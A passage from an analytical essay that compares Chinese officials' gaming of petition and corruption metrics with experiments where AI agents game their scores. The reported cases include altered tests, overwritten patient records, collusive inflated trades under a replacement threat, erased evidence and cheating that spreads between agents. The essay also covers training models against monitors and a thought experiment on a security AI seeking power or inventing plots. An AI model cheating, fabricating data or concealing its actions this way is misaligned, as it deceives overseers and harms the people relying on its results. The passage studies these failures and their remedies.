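The first two rows come from Ma, and the third from an essay by Lü Jingsheng that Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*. Zhejiang also reports that 73 per cent of its alerts, about 145,000, proved correct when checked. The other 53,000 or so were presumably false or unconfirmed. Only 59,000 alerts became leads, so "correct" probably often means that there was a real irregularity, such as a duplicate payment, and not that anyone was corrupt. The three places may well count alerts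 and leads differently, so the last column doesn't reliably show which software is best.

These figures are much more informative than the number of "prevented" petition trips, because they include alerts that came to nothing. But a large number of alerts also makes a system look successful. Ma cautions that if nobody assesses the alerts, the result will be *shuzi tanpai*, which roughly means allocating cases by number, as the quotas of earlier campaigns did. There is no evidence so far that inspectors have invented corruption to match their software's output. But officials have become more cautious. Wang Conghu, a public administration professor who studies tendering, told Phoenix's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026) that some people who run tenders now hesitate even to hold normal meetings with companies.

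Large language models have a smaller part in this work. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* reports that in March 2025 inspectors in the north-eastern city of Suihua used DeepSeek to find three dead people who were still receiving old-age subsidies, though comparing payments with a list of deaths doesn't really require a language model. Southeast University has built a model called Qingjian to assist inspectors at every stage, from receiving a complaint to reviewing the finished case. The discipline commission wants such models to advance "steadily and prudently", and for now they mostly answer questions and help with documents.

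### How far up the software reaches

Most of the people in the published cases are minor officials, such as a village cadre who claimed unemployment insurance while drawing a public subsidy and the deputy director of a nursing home who invented care payments. The discipline authorities punished 412,000 people in the first half of 2026, 74 of them at provincial or ministerial rank or above, according to Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses anti-corruption work during local inspection* (2026). None of the published accounts describes an automatic alert exposing any of the 74.

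Technology has helped investigate some fairly senior officials. Phoenix mentions Yao Qian, a department head at the national securities regulator who took 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, once worth over 60 million yuan. It lists him among officials whom the authorities used AI, big data or blockchain analysis to catch, so his case doesn't show that AI picked him out. Investigators also used data analysis to trace the links between Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, and his business partners and subordinates. Yang doesn't say that software first raised suspicion of Li. Using software to find evidence against someone investigators have already chosen threatens the leadership much less than letting it choose whom to investigate.

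Cowhig points out that the effect of these systems depends on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. Leaders who control both don't need a red list to protect themselves, because they can leave their own bank and property records unconnected to the system. The discipline commission has a similar advantage over the officials it investigates. Takshashila's *Swatting Flies & Caging Tigers* (2026) notes that the commission's January communiqué mentioned "blind spots", and interprets a new emphasis on reporting to the national legislature as a possible check on the commission's power. Clerks at the petition office took bribes to delete registrations, and inspectors who can remove alerts could take bribes to do so too.

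## Experiments in which AI agents game their scores

The inspectors' software in Zhejiang mostly compares records with rules that people wrote, which leaves it little room to game anything. An AI agent has much more room, because it is a language model that can run commands, edit files and send messages over many steps, and developers train it by rewarding high scores. Simple AI systems gamed such scores years ago. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes one that steered a boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Many current models cheat even though they can usually explain what the user wanted.

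### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes raised its score on programming tasks by altering the scoring code or finding the stored answer. METR caught this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30 per cent of runs. Seeing the program may have prompted the cheating, but those tasks may also have been harder.

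After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried different instructions on one task, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour. The model planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat", 95 per cent when METR asked for methods the designer probably intended, and 70 per cent when METR asked it not to reward hack. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences mean little.

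METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way o3 did, but people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to measure the length of tasks the model could complete half the time, based on how long they would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

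### How training rewards cheating

A model gets no reward for a high score on METR's tests, so METR treats cheating on them as evidence of a habit the model learned in training, where cheating was rewarded.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this idea on four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair had been through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks more often than the first, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models struggled with the harder tasks, which gave them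 less chance to cheat.

Learning to cheat may also affect a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero's summary of a November 2025 Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute then ran their own version, and their paper's cautious title, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggests that they found a weaker effect.

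Researchers often build the conditions in which models cheat, which is another reason for caution. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of reward hacking and called their evidence consistent but weak. In one of them, models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward, but in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The review considers it settled that models can do such things, but not that they would in natural conditions.

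### Agents with targets to meet

The experiment that looks most like a Chinese official's contract is *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), in which six AI agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee trade. The researchers saw no misconduct when they told the agents only to maximise profit. They then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target, and added: "Miss it, you are replaced."

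GPT-6 Astra ran one of two rival coffee roasters and proposed that they sell each other the same kind of coffee at absurd prices. When another copy of Astra ran the second roaster, each sold the other 30 kilos at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 in revenue. The roasters made such trades in all three runs with two Astras, all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the partner, and two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, so Astra needed a willing partner, just as a county needed a clerk who would take a bribe.

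In a version with a profit target, two Astras sold each other a single kilo of green coffee for $12,000. One of them then turned away real orders from shops because roasting would have used up the overpriced kilo and made its accounts look worse.

The experiment had only three runs per pairing. Its instructions also made revenue the only thing that counted and left the method up to the agent, which comes close to permitting misconduct. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the misconduct came from the threat of replacement.

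*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents clearer rules. It tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model treated the other 25 patients' test results as "data entry errors" and overwrote them with values that qualified. In other scenarios, agents deleted audit flags or invented data.

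Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8 per cent of runs and nine of the 12 models did in at least a quarter. Other AI models judged the runs, and no human checked their verdicts. When later shown their own violations, seven of the 11 models that had committed any called at least 82 per cent of them unethical. This resembles Gao's account of officials who know the harm they are doing.

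Small changes in the setting greatly affected how often agents broke the rules. Agents preparing data for a journal article broke them in 66.7 per cent of runs, but agents doing nearly the same work for a grant renewal did so in 4.5 per cent. Newer models weren't reliably better. The rate rose from 6.3 per cent in GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent in GPT-5.5, while it fell from 55.6 to 43.8 per cent between versions of Google's Gemini Pro.

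### Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads

In all these studies except the coffee trades, an agent cheated by itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other. The study used six commercial models in 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions registered in advance. The total was 20,111 agents, with an agent that worked for several rounds counted once per round.

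Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code just to pass them, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the faulty test or report the fault, while a cheating agent made the test pass.

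Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33 per cent of agents cheated, even though the record was empty. In a further experiment, Vaid traced most of this cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

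Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
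| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid suggests that agents treat a cheat's acceptance as permission to cheat, and that the cheat shows them a method they might not have found. The evidence supports both explanations. Changing only the label on the same code changed how many agents copied it, which fits the first. A third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost certainly rejected, which fits the second, because a rejected cheat can still teach a method.

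The habit carried over to a new problem, but mostly within the same conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

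In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and marked nothing as accepted. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

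None of the 3,055 agents working on the other problem cheated, so the evidence that cheating spreads through networks comes from a single programming problem. If the 2 per cent figure includes agents working on the problem where none cheated, part of the gap comes from the choice of problem rather than from the neighbours.

The results also come mostly from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. Other OpenAI models showed the same pattern. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in GPT-5.6 Terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments therefore show convincingly that cheating can spread among some current models, but they do not show that it always will.

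### Other evidence that cheating spreads

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated and then showed the small models' code to other models. After ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9 per cent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. This nearly reverses the earlier pattern, in which Anthropic's models resisted this kind of influence and OpenAI's didn't. The model versions and kinds of cheating differed between the experiments, so a model that resists one form of cheating may well copy another.

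Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also found that agents that assigned work could come to favour the cheating agents, because the cheaters appeared to succeed more often. Similarly, Chinese cities that exaggerate their growth improve their leaders' chances of promotion.

Cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on mathematical proofs and told them not to cheat, but 14 per cent did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one of them found a way to get false proofs accepted. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found them. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Tbreak reports that about 24 per cent of the agents warned others, filed complaints or refused to take part, but had no way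 to stop the cheating.

Such spread is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board in 2026. Those agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without any encouragement.

### The agents' methods and the officials'

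The agents' behaviour fits the five ways of moving a count well. Some of the examples below come from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who tested models in eight settings that could be gamed, five of which involved no coding. Every leading model they tested gamed most of these settings at least some of the time.

| Way of moving the count | Officials | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | Pay the back wages | Write correct code, where the tests allow it |
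| Suppress the signal | Stop petitioners on their way to Beijing | Offer the rating link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
| Edit the record | Have a petition deleted | Alter a test, or overwrite patients' results |
| Reclassify the event | Enter a group visit as several individual ones | Log a colleague's sale as the agent's own |
| Produce the countable thing | Arrest harmless people to fill a quota | Swap coffee at inflated prices |

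Altering a test is perhaps the closest match to deleting a petition. Both leave the underlying problem, whether broken code or a dispute, unresolved, and the person reading the result can't tell. Some agents also hide what they did. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then erased the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

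Officials and models game their scores for different reasons, though. A county secretary pays a bribe because he fears for his career, and he would probably pay less if Beijing reduced the penalty. A model cheats mainly because of what training rewarded. Removing a threat from its instructions may help in a case like CoffeeBench, but the model keeps the tendency it learned in training. For example, o3 cheated on METR's tasks without any threat.

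An official weighs the price of a bribe against the price of a settlement, whereas an AI agent can often alter a file as easily as it can write one. But one county secretary may pay a bribe that would disgust another, while thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so a bad habit can appear in all of them at once. Good habits can be shared too, as when all 84 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test.

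Most of these experiments make honest success impossible, through a broken test or a target out of reach. In that respect the agents are more like powerless neighbourhood officials than county secretaries. The results show what agents do when honest work can't produce the required score, and would greatly overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In Gomez (2026), *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, cheating fell almost to zero when the tests worked properly.

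### Which remedies worked

Gomez's main experiment gave nine problems with faulty tests to eight models that had cheated fairly often in a first round of testing. Some agents had an alternative to cheating, a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority. Some received a written policy against cheating, and some had both. Each figure below covers 360 runs.

| What Gomez added | Share of runs with cheating |
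|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the agents solved as many problems as before. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated, and one of them had cheated more than usual when it had only the tool or only the policy. Cases in which an agent wrote in the expected answers fell from 50 to 4, but cases in which it altered the test files fell only from 35 to 15.

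The Party secretary in Hebei with a hard target and no policy for meeting it had no such tool. He could have told his superiors that the target was impossible, but they might have held it against him, whereas Gomez's agents risked nothing by reporting a fault.

Vaid found that warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating, but only if they came early. When the record contained one unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that having agents review code reduced cheating as well, though separate reviewers sometimes rejected honest work.

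In CoffeeBench, revaluing each firm's stock at market prices at the end of a run reduced the number of runs with inflated trades under the profit target from 6 of 12 to 1 of 12. But the two Astras began to manipulate the market price by holding back coffee from the shops and selling it to each other at the highest price that counted under the rules. A single sentence warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud eliminated the inflated trades under pressure, and the agents turned to legitimate methods such as selling below cost. This result was much better than METR's with o3, perhaps because the models were newer or because fraud is easier to recognise than a coding shortcut.

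Developers can also intervene during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested several methods on a small Qwen model. Penalising detected cheats cut reward hacking from 38 to 15 per cent on one set of unfamiliar coding problems and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. Removing examples of cheating from the model's early training data kept reward hacking near zero throughout later training. Both methods preserved honest performance better than inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with disobedience. Rogero reports that inoculation prompting had worked well for Anthropic, but mainly at preventing the wider misbehaviour that followed from learning to cheat.

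Penalizing cheating can backfire if the detector is poor. METR and Rogero warn that training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal its cheating, and Rogero cites experiments in which this happened. Similarly, when penalties for registered petitions became heavier, Chinese officials paid to have the registrations deleted.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies tested policing or political security, and most used programming tasks. Nearly half the scenarios by Li, Fung and colleagues concerned health care and drug trials, and the rest covered fields such as finance, logistics and content moderation. Nearly all the scores rewarded higher numbers, such as more tests passed or more revenue booked. The customer-service rating resembles a petition count more than the other scores do, because an agent can improve it by keeping unhappy people from being heard.

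Many Chinese police bureaus say they have adopted DeepSeek, but Li, Fung and colleagues left it out of their tests because of their institution's policy, and CoffeeBench tested it only without the revenue target. The Chinese models tested in the 40 scenarios broke the rules in 25 to 44 per cent of runs, a similar rate to many of the American models.

A policing experiment would also be harder to score. Vaid could count cheats because the correct answer to each programming problem was known, and the remedies in *Countdown-Code* need similar information during training. Police have no such answer for the petitioners they stop, so they would have trouble distinguishing an agent that prevents trips from one that only reports preventing them.

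## Would an advanced security AI accuse the elite or invent threats?

No policing experiment has tested what an AI would do if a ruler put it in charge of his security, so claims about this rest on history, arithmetic and thought experiments. The best-known thought experiment comes from *Nexus* (2024), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

### Harari's defence minister

Harari imagines a future dictator whose Surveillance and Security Algorithm wakes him to warn that his defence minister is about to stage a coup. The dictator may die if he ignores the warning, but if he acts on it, he has let a machine decide which of his ministers to destroy. According to the online summary *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, power then begins to pass from the ruler to the system that interprets the world for him.

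The dictator can't tell from the warning alone why the algorithm produced it. The algorithm may have made a mistake, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for finding plots. Or it may be working properly, since keeping a dictator in power involves watching the people closest to him, and even a loyal minister might dread a system that did this well. It may also be seeking power itself and trying to remove the minister.

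Harari takes this last possibility seriously, and SuperSummary's study guide *Nexus* quotes him calling dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". He told the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that autocrats have always had most to fear from a powerful subordinate they couldn't control, and that an AI would be one. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI trying to take over the United States would have to get past Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one paranoid person.

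A reviewer in Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* objects that Harari gives AI an agency and intent it does not have. The objection is partly fair, since no security system is known to have schemed against a ruler's ministers. But an algorithm could gain influence without intending to. If developers reward it whenever the ruler acts on a warning, training will favour the kinds of warnings he acts on, and a paranoid ruler will act on accusations against people he already distrusts.

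A person could also be behind the accusation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If a police chief had made the dictator's algorithm secretly loyal to himself, he could use it to get rid of the defence minister, and the dictator would think the advice came from a neutral machine.

Harari's scenario also gives the dictator fewer choices than he would probably have. He could sleep somewhere else that night, ask another commander whether any troops have moved, or detain the minister for a day while someone investigates. A coup needs soldiers and vehicles, which people can look for. The dictator is trapped only if everything he hears comes through the algorithm, or if the accusation is too vague to check.

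### Why an AI guarding a ruler would watch insiders

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes those who died naturally or left through elections and similar procedures.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by government insiders | 205 | 68% |
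| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are also a tiny group. Suppose Svolik's shares apply to a country with 3,000 senior officials and 1.4 billion other people. Even if uprisings and public pressure both count as threats from the public, the average senior official poses about 1.5 million times as much risk of overthrow as the average citizen. An AI told to minimise that risk with a limited number of investigators would have them investigate senior officials first.

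The shares may not apply to every country. Svolik's count covers many kinds of autocracy, and a country whose army seizes power every few years contributes more cases than one with a stable ruling party. Popular uprisings may also be rare partly because autocrats work hard to prevent them, in which case the figures understate how dangerous the public would be if nobody watched it. The dangers from elites and from the public are connected. In 2011 Egypt's generals pushed out President Hosni Mubarak after more than two weeks of mass protests, and an AI that watched only the generals would have missed much of their reason for acting.

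Whom the AI investigates also depends on how its instruction is worded. An AI scored on petition counts has little reason to investigate ministers, because ministers don't petition, but an AI told to keep the leader in office does. An AI told to keep the ruling party in power might decide that the leader himself is a threat to the party, for example because he refuses to name a successor.

Developers would have trouble training an AI for any of these larger goals. A ruler usually falls only once, and on nearly every day before that he survives whatever the AI does, so his survival provides almost no feedback. Developers would have to train on more frequent proxies, such as past convictions for treason or the ruler's ratings of the AI's reports. The AI would then learn to find people like those whom earlier rulers purged, or to please the current ruler. The argument that an AI would accuse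 the elite therefore applies best to one that can work out from a general instruction who is most able to carry out a coup. Today's models could follow that reasoning, since it takes only a few sentences.

The elite might not allow such a system. Some Chinese buyers have asked for red lists that exempt officials, and three local governments in Hunan stopped using Zero Trust. A ruler might overrule his officials, though, because the same technology could make him less dependent on them. Forethought argues that a ruler who had seized power could replace even the loyal supporters of his coup with AI systems. Officials who expected to be replaced would have a reason to remove him while he still needed them.

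### Three plotters among 3,000 officials

An AI could accuse many innocent officials without gaming anything. Suppose that 3 of the 3,000 senior officials are plotting, and that the AI classifies plotters and loyal officials correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will usually flag all three plotters, or 2.85 on average. It will also flag 5 per cent of the other 2,997, which is about 150 people. The chance that a flagged official is really plotting is

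2.85 / (2.85 + 149.85) = 1.9 per cent

A more accurate detector does much better.

| Accuracy on both groups | Plotters flagged | Loyal officials flagged | Chance that a flagged official is plotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.85 | 150 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 2.97 | 30 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 3.00 | 3 | 50% |

A ruler who saw the figure of 1.9 per cent might be expected to ignore the list, but he could have a rational motive to purge everyone on it. Let p be the chance that a flagged official is plotting, C the cost to the ruler of removing a loyal official, and L the loss he expects if he leaves a plotter in place. Removing the official makes sense to him if

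p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If he thinks a coup would be 100 times as bad for him as losing a good minister, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The AI's figure is above that, so he would remove all 153 people, including about 150 loyal officials, even if he understood the statistics perfectly.

This calculation leaves out how the remaining 2,847 officials would react. They would know that the ruler had removed many loyal colleagues, and if only one in 950 of them decided to strike first, he would face three plotters again. The Roman historian Herodian writes that the emperor Commodus died in AD 192 because his mistress found her own name on a list of people he meant to execute. Cassius Dio tells almost the same story about the emperor Domitian, who died a century earlier, so the story may be a legend, but the motive is easy to believe. A ruler could reduce this danger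 with milder measures, such as moving a flagged general to a post without troops.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the underlying problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". As with the Tianjin software, a lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more harmless people, who may then turn against the government. In their example, ten of a million citizens are real threats. A system that is 99 per cent accurate would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

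They argue that neither better AI nor more computing power can ever remove this trade-off, because threats are so rare. They are right that it will remain but too pessimistic about how bad it has to be, because the number of false alarms also depends on the error rate. The elite is also an easier case than the public. In the example above, one official in 1,000 is plotting, while in their example it is one citizen in 100,000, so the same 99 per cent accuracy makes an alert about an official roughly 90 times as likely to be right. The 3,000 officials are also few enough for investigators to study individually.

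But high accuracy may be out of reach for other reasons. Plotters know that they are under surveillance, and Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. A defence minister talks to generals every day whether or not he is planning a coup. Any one country has also had few recent coups from which an AI could learn to tell plotters from loyal officials.

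### How an AI could invent threats

An AI that is scored on the number of threats it finds has the same incentive as a Soviet regional police chief or a Colombian colonel. As long as real plots are common, it can score well by finding them. Once they become rare, it can keep up its score only by counting weaker cases, such as a joke about the leader or a dinner among retired officers. The experiments with AI agents suggest that it is more likely to cheat at this point, because most of the cheating in them occurred when honest work couldn't produce the required score.

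The AI could also invent threats without anyone setting a quota, if arrests serve as proof that it was right. Suppose that police interrogate the 153 flagged officials and obtain confessions from the three plotters and from 90 of the 150 loyal ones. Official records now list 93 confirmed plotters, so the AI appears to have been right 61 per cent of the time, when the true figure is about 2 per cent. If developers train the next version on those confessions, it will learn what the 90 innocent people had in common, perhaps that they had all studied abroad. It will then flag other officials who studied abroad, and some of them will confess too.

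An AI agent that can send messages might go further and create the plot, as some police informers have done. Yevno Azef led the terrorist wing of Russia's Socialist Revolutionary Party while working as a paid agent of the tsar's secret police. He betrayed many of his comrades, but in 1904 he also organised the assassination of Vyacheslav Plehve, the interior minister in charge of the police who paid him. An AI agent posing as a dissident online could encourage hundreds of people at once to discuss violence, then report them. Its reports would contain genuine messages from real people. No such case is documented, but undercover accounts are an obvious use for the technology.

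Repression can also create real opponents, so that an inflated estimate of the danger becomes accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's Covid controls as an example. Health codes confined people without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In October 2022, banners attacking the country's leader appeared on a Beijing bridge. In November, people in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper, and some made political demands. The government announced a broad easing of the rules on 7 December, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

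This case shows that automated controls can add to public anger, but the lockdowns themselves were probably a much bigger cause. People confined to their homes for weeks would have been angry even if neighbours rather than software had enforced the rules. Still, an AI scored on threats found would have benefited from the protests, because they gave it more opponents to report. If it had been scored on the ruler's long-term survival instead, it would have had a reason to recommend easing the rules sooner.

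What the AI does therefore depends a great deal on its score.

| What raises the AI's score | An easy way to raise it | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| Few recorded petitions and protests | Hide or reclassify them | People with grievances |
| Many threats found | Flag harmless people, or provoke them | Anyone without protection |
| A lower estimated risk of a coup | Remove everyone able to stage one | Ministers and generals |
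| The ruler's approval of its reports | Confirm what he already suspects | Whomever he distrusts |

The evidence that a security AI would invent threats is better than the evidence that it would accuse the elite. Police and soldiers in several countries filled quotas with harmless people, and AI agents have fabricated results to meet targets. The claim that an AI would accuse the elite is an inference from Svolik's figures, and Stalin's destruction of his own elite doesn't support it much, because he approved the names himself. An AI could also do both. If it scored more for exposing a minister than a farmer, and nobody had exempted ministers, it would have a reason to invent plots among the elite.

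### Has AI made autocrats safer so far?

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats is *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study by the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues. They compared almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest. After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

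Places that buy cameras differ in other ways from places that don't, so a simple comparison could not have shown this. The researchers used the weather instead. People protest more on fine days, but fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software in the two years after they won a police contract than they had before.

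The result is good evidence that facial recognition helped police control protests. However, the study's data on unrest come from news reports, so the estimates would exaggerate the effect if tighter policing made protests harder to report. We can infer little from the result about the problems in Harari's scenario, because the study measured neither coups nor the number of people police wrongly stopped. Judging whether a minister is loyal is also much harder than recognising a face in a crowd.

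An economic model in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) helps explain why rulers would want the technology even if it solved nobody's problems. According to the paper, autocrats have traditionally used public spending to persuade the population that it is better off under them, or to buy the support of a small elite and so prevent a coup. With better surveillance, a ruler in the model can spend less on the public and still reduce its willingness to revolt by the same amount. The county official who finds it cheaper to stop petitioners than to settle their disputes makes a similar choice.

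Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, are more concerned about what the ruler comes to believe. They argue that democracies can correct their leaders' mistakes through elections and open criticism, while autocracies lack these and may be tempted to use AI as a substitute. But censorship and fear have already distorted the data the AI learns from, so it may repeat the ruler's own assumptions back to him in a form that looks objective. He would then become more confident without being better informed, which could make him more dangerous to other countries as well as his own.

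This argument does not rest on measurement, but it is compatible with the findings of Beraja and his colleagues. Cameras may help police clear a square while the leadership remains mistaken about why people went there. The argument and the findings would conflict only if AI left autocrats so ill-informed that they also lost control of the streets, and there is no sign of that in the Chinese data up to 2020.

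Anastasopoulos and Lian take a middle position. They accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule by identifying known people, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human investigators. They doubt that it can find the few dangerous people among millions of ordinary citizens. They also argue that people who believe the state sees everything will pretend to be loyal, which misleads the rulers about how much support they have.

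Iran is one of their examples. After the 2022 protests, the government installed cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but women kept defying it, and in January 2026 protesters filled the streets in all 31 provinces. The government survived by having its forces shoot people, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The technology didn't prevent the defiance or the uprising, though it may have helped police identify people afterwards.

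The most recent assessment of China is *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published on 30 November. It describes AI as a workaround for the long-standing fragmentation of the security bureaucracy. Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the agencies that do the work, and AI platforms are meant to give the centre a better view of them. Rinaldi and Mei warn that this attempt to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones. One plausible vulnerability is that the leadership will have more confidence in what the platforms report, even though the data will come from the same local bureaus that used to hide petitions.

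### What a ruler would need in order to trust it

Many of the AI agents in the experiments cheated because training had rewarded it, even though they had no careers to protect. Defenders of security AI can correctly argue that an AI lacks the motives of bribery and promotion that lead officials to cheat, but not that it has no reason to cheat.

Because an AI has no career, the ruler also loses his usual methods of control. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, points out that a state can't put an AI agent on trial, jail it or frighten it into a confession, and that any loyalty it shows is simulated. He concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. That may be too strong, since engineers can retrain an AI or switch it off, which is easier than dismissing a general with an army. But the ruler then depends on the engineers, who do have careers, and has to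 know what they rewarded in training and whether they are loyal.

Cheaper audits are a more promising answer to hidden petitions. An AI could compare every petition with train tickets, hospital records and calls to the hotline, much as Zero Trust could check road projects against satellite images. This would help the ruler only if he kept the auditors and their data out of the control of the officials being audited. He would also have to want the findings, even if they showed that his own policy caused the complaints.

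Alleged plots are harder to audit. When police arrest people early, there may be little evidence apart from recorded conversations, and an AI that handles all the recordings could fabricate one. The ruler would need evidence that never passed through the system, such as weapons in a warehouse or a witness the AI didn't choose.

He could also test the AI by having a few trusted officers pretend to plot. This would show whether it could find a plot, though a capable model might recognise the exercise and behave unusually well. To measure false accusations, he would need the same test as the Tianjin police, which means leaving some flagged officials alone. If he chose 30 of the 153 at random, and all three plotters were on the list, there would be a 48 per cent chance of leaving at least one plotter free. Few rulers would accept that risk, although they could reduce the danger by keeping the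 30 away from troops during the test.

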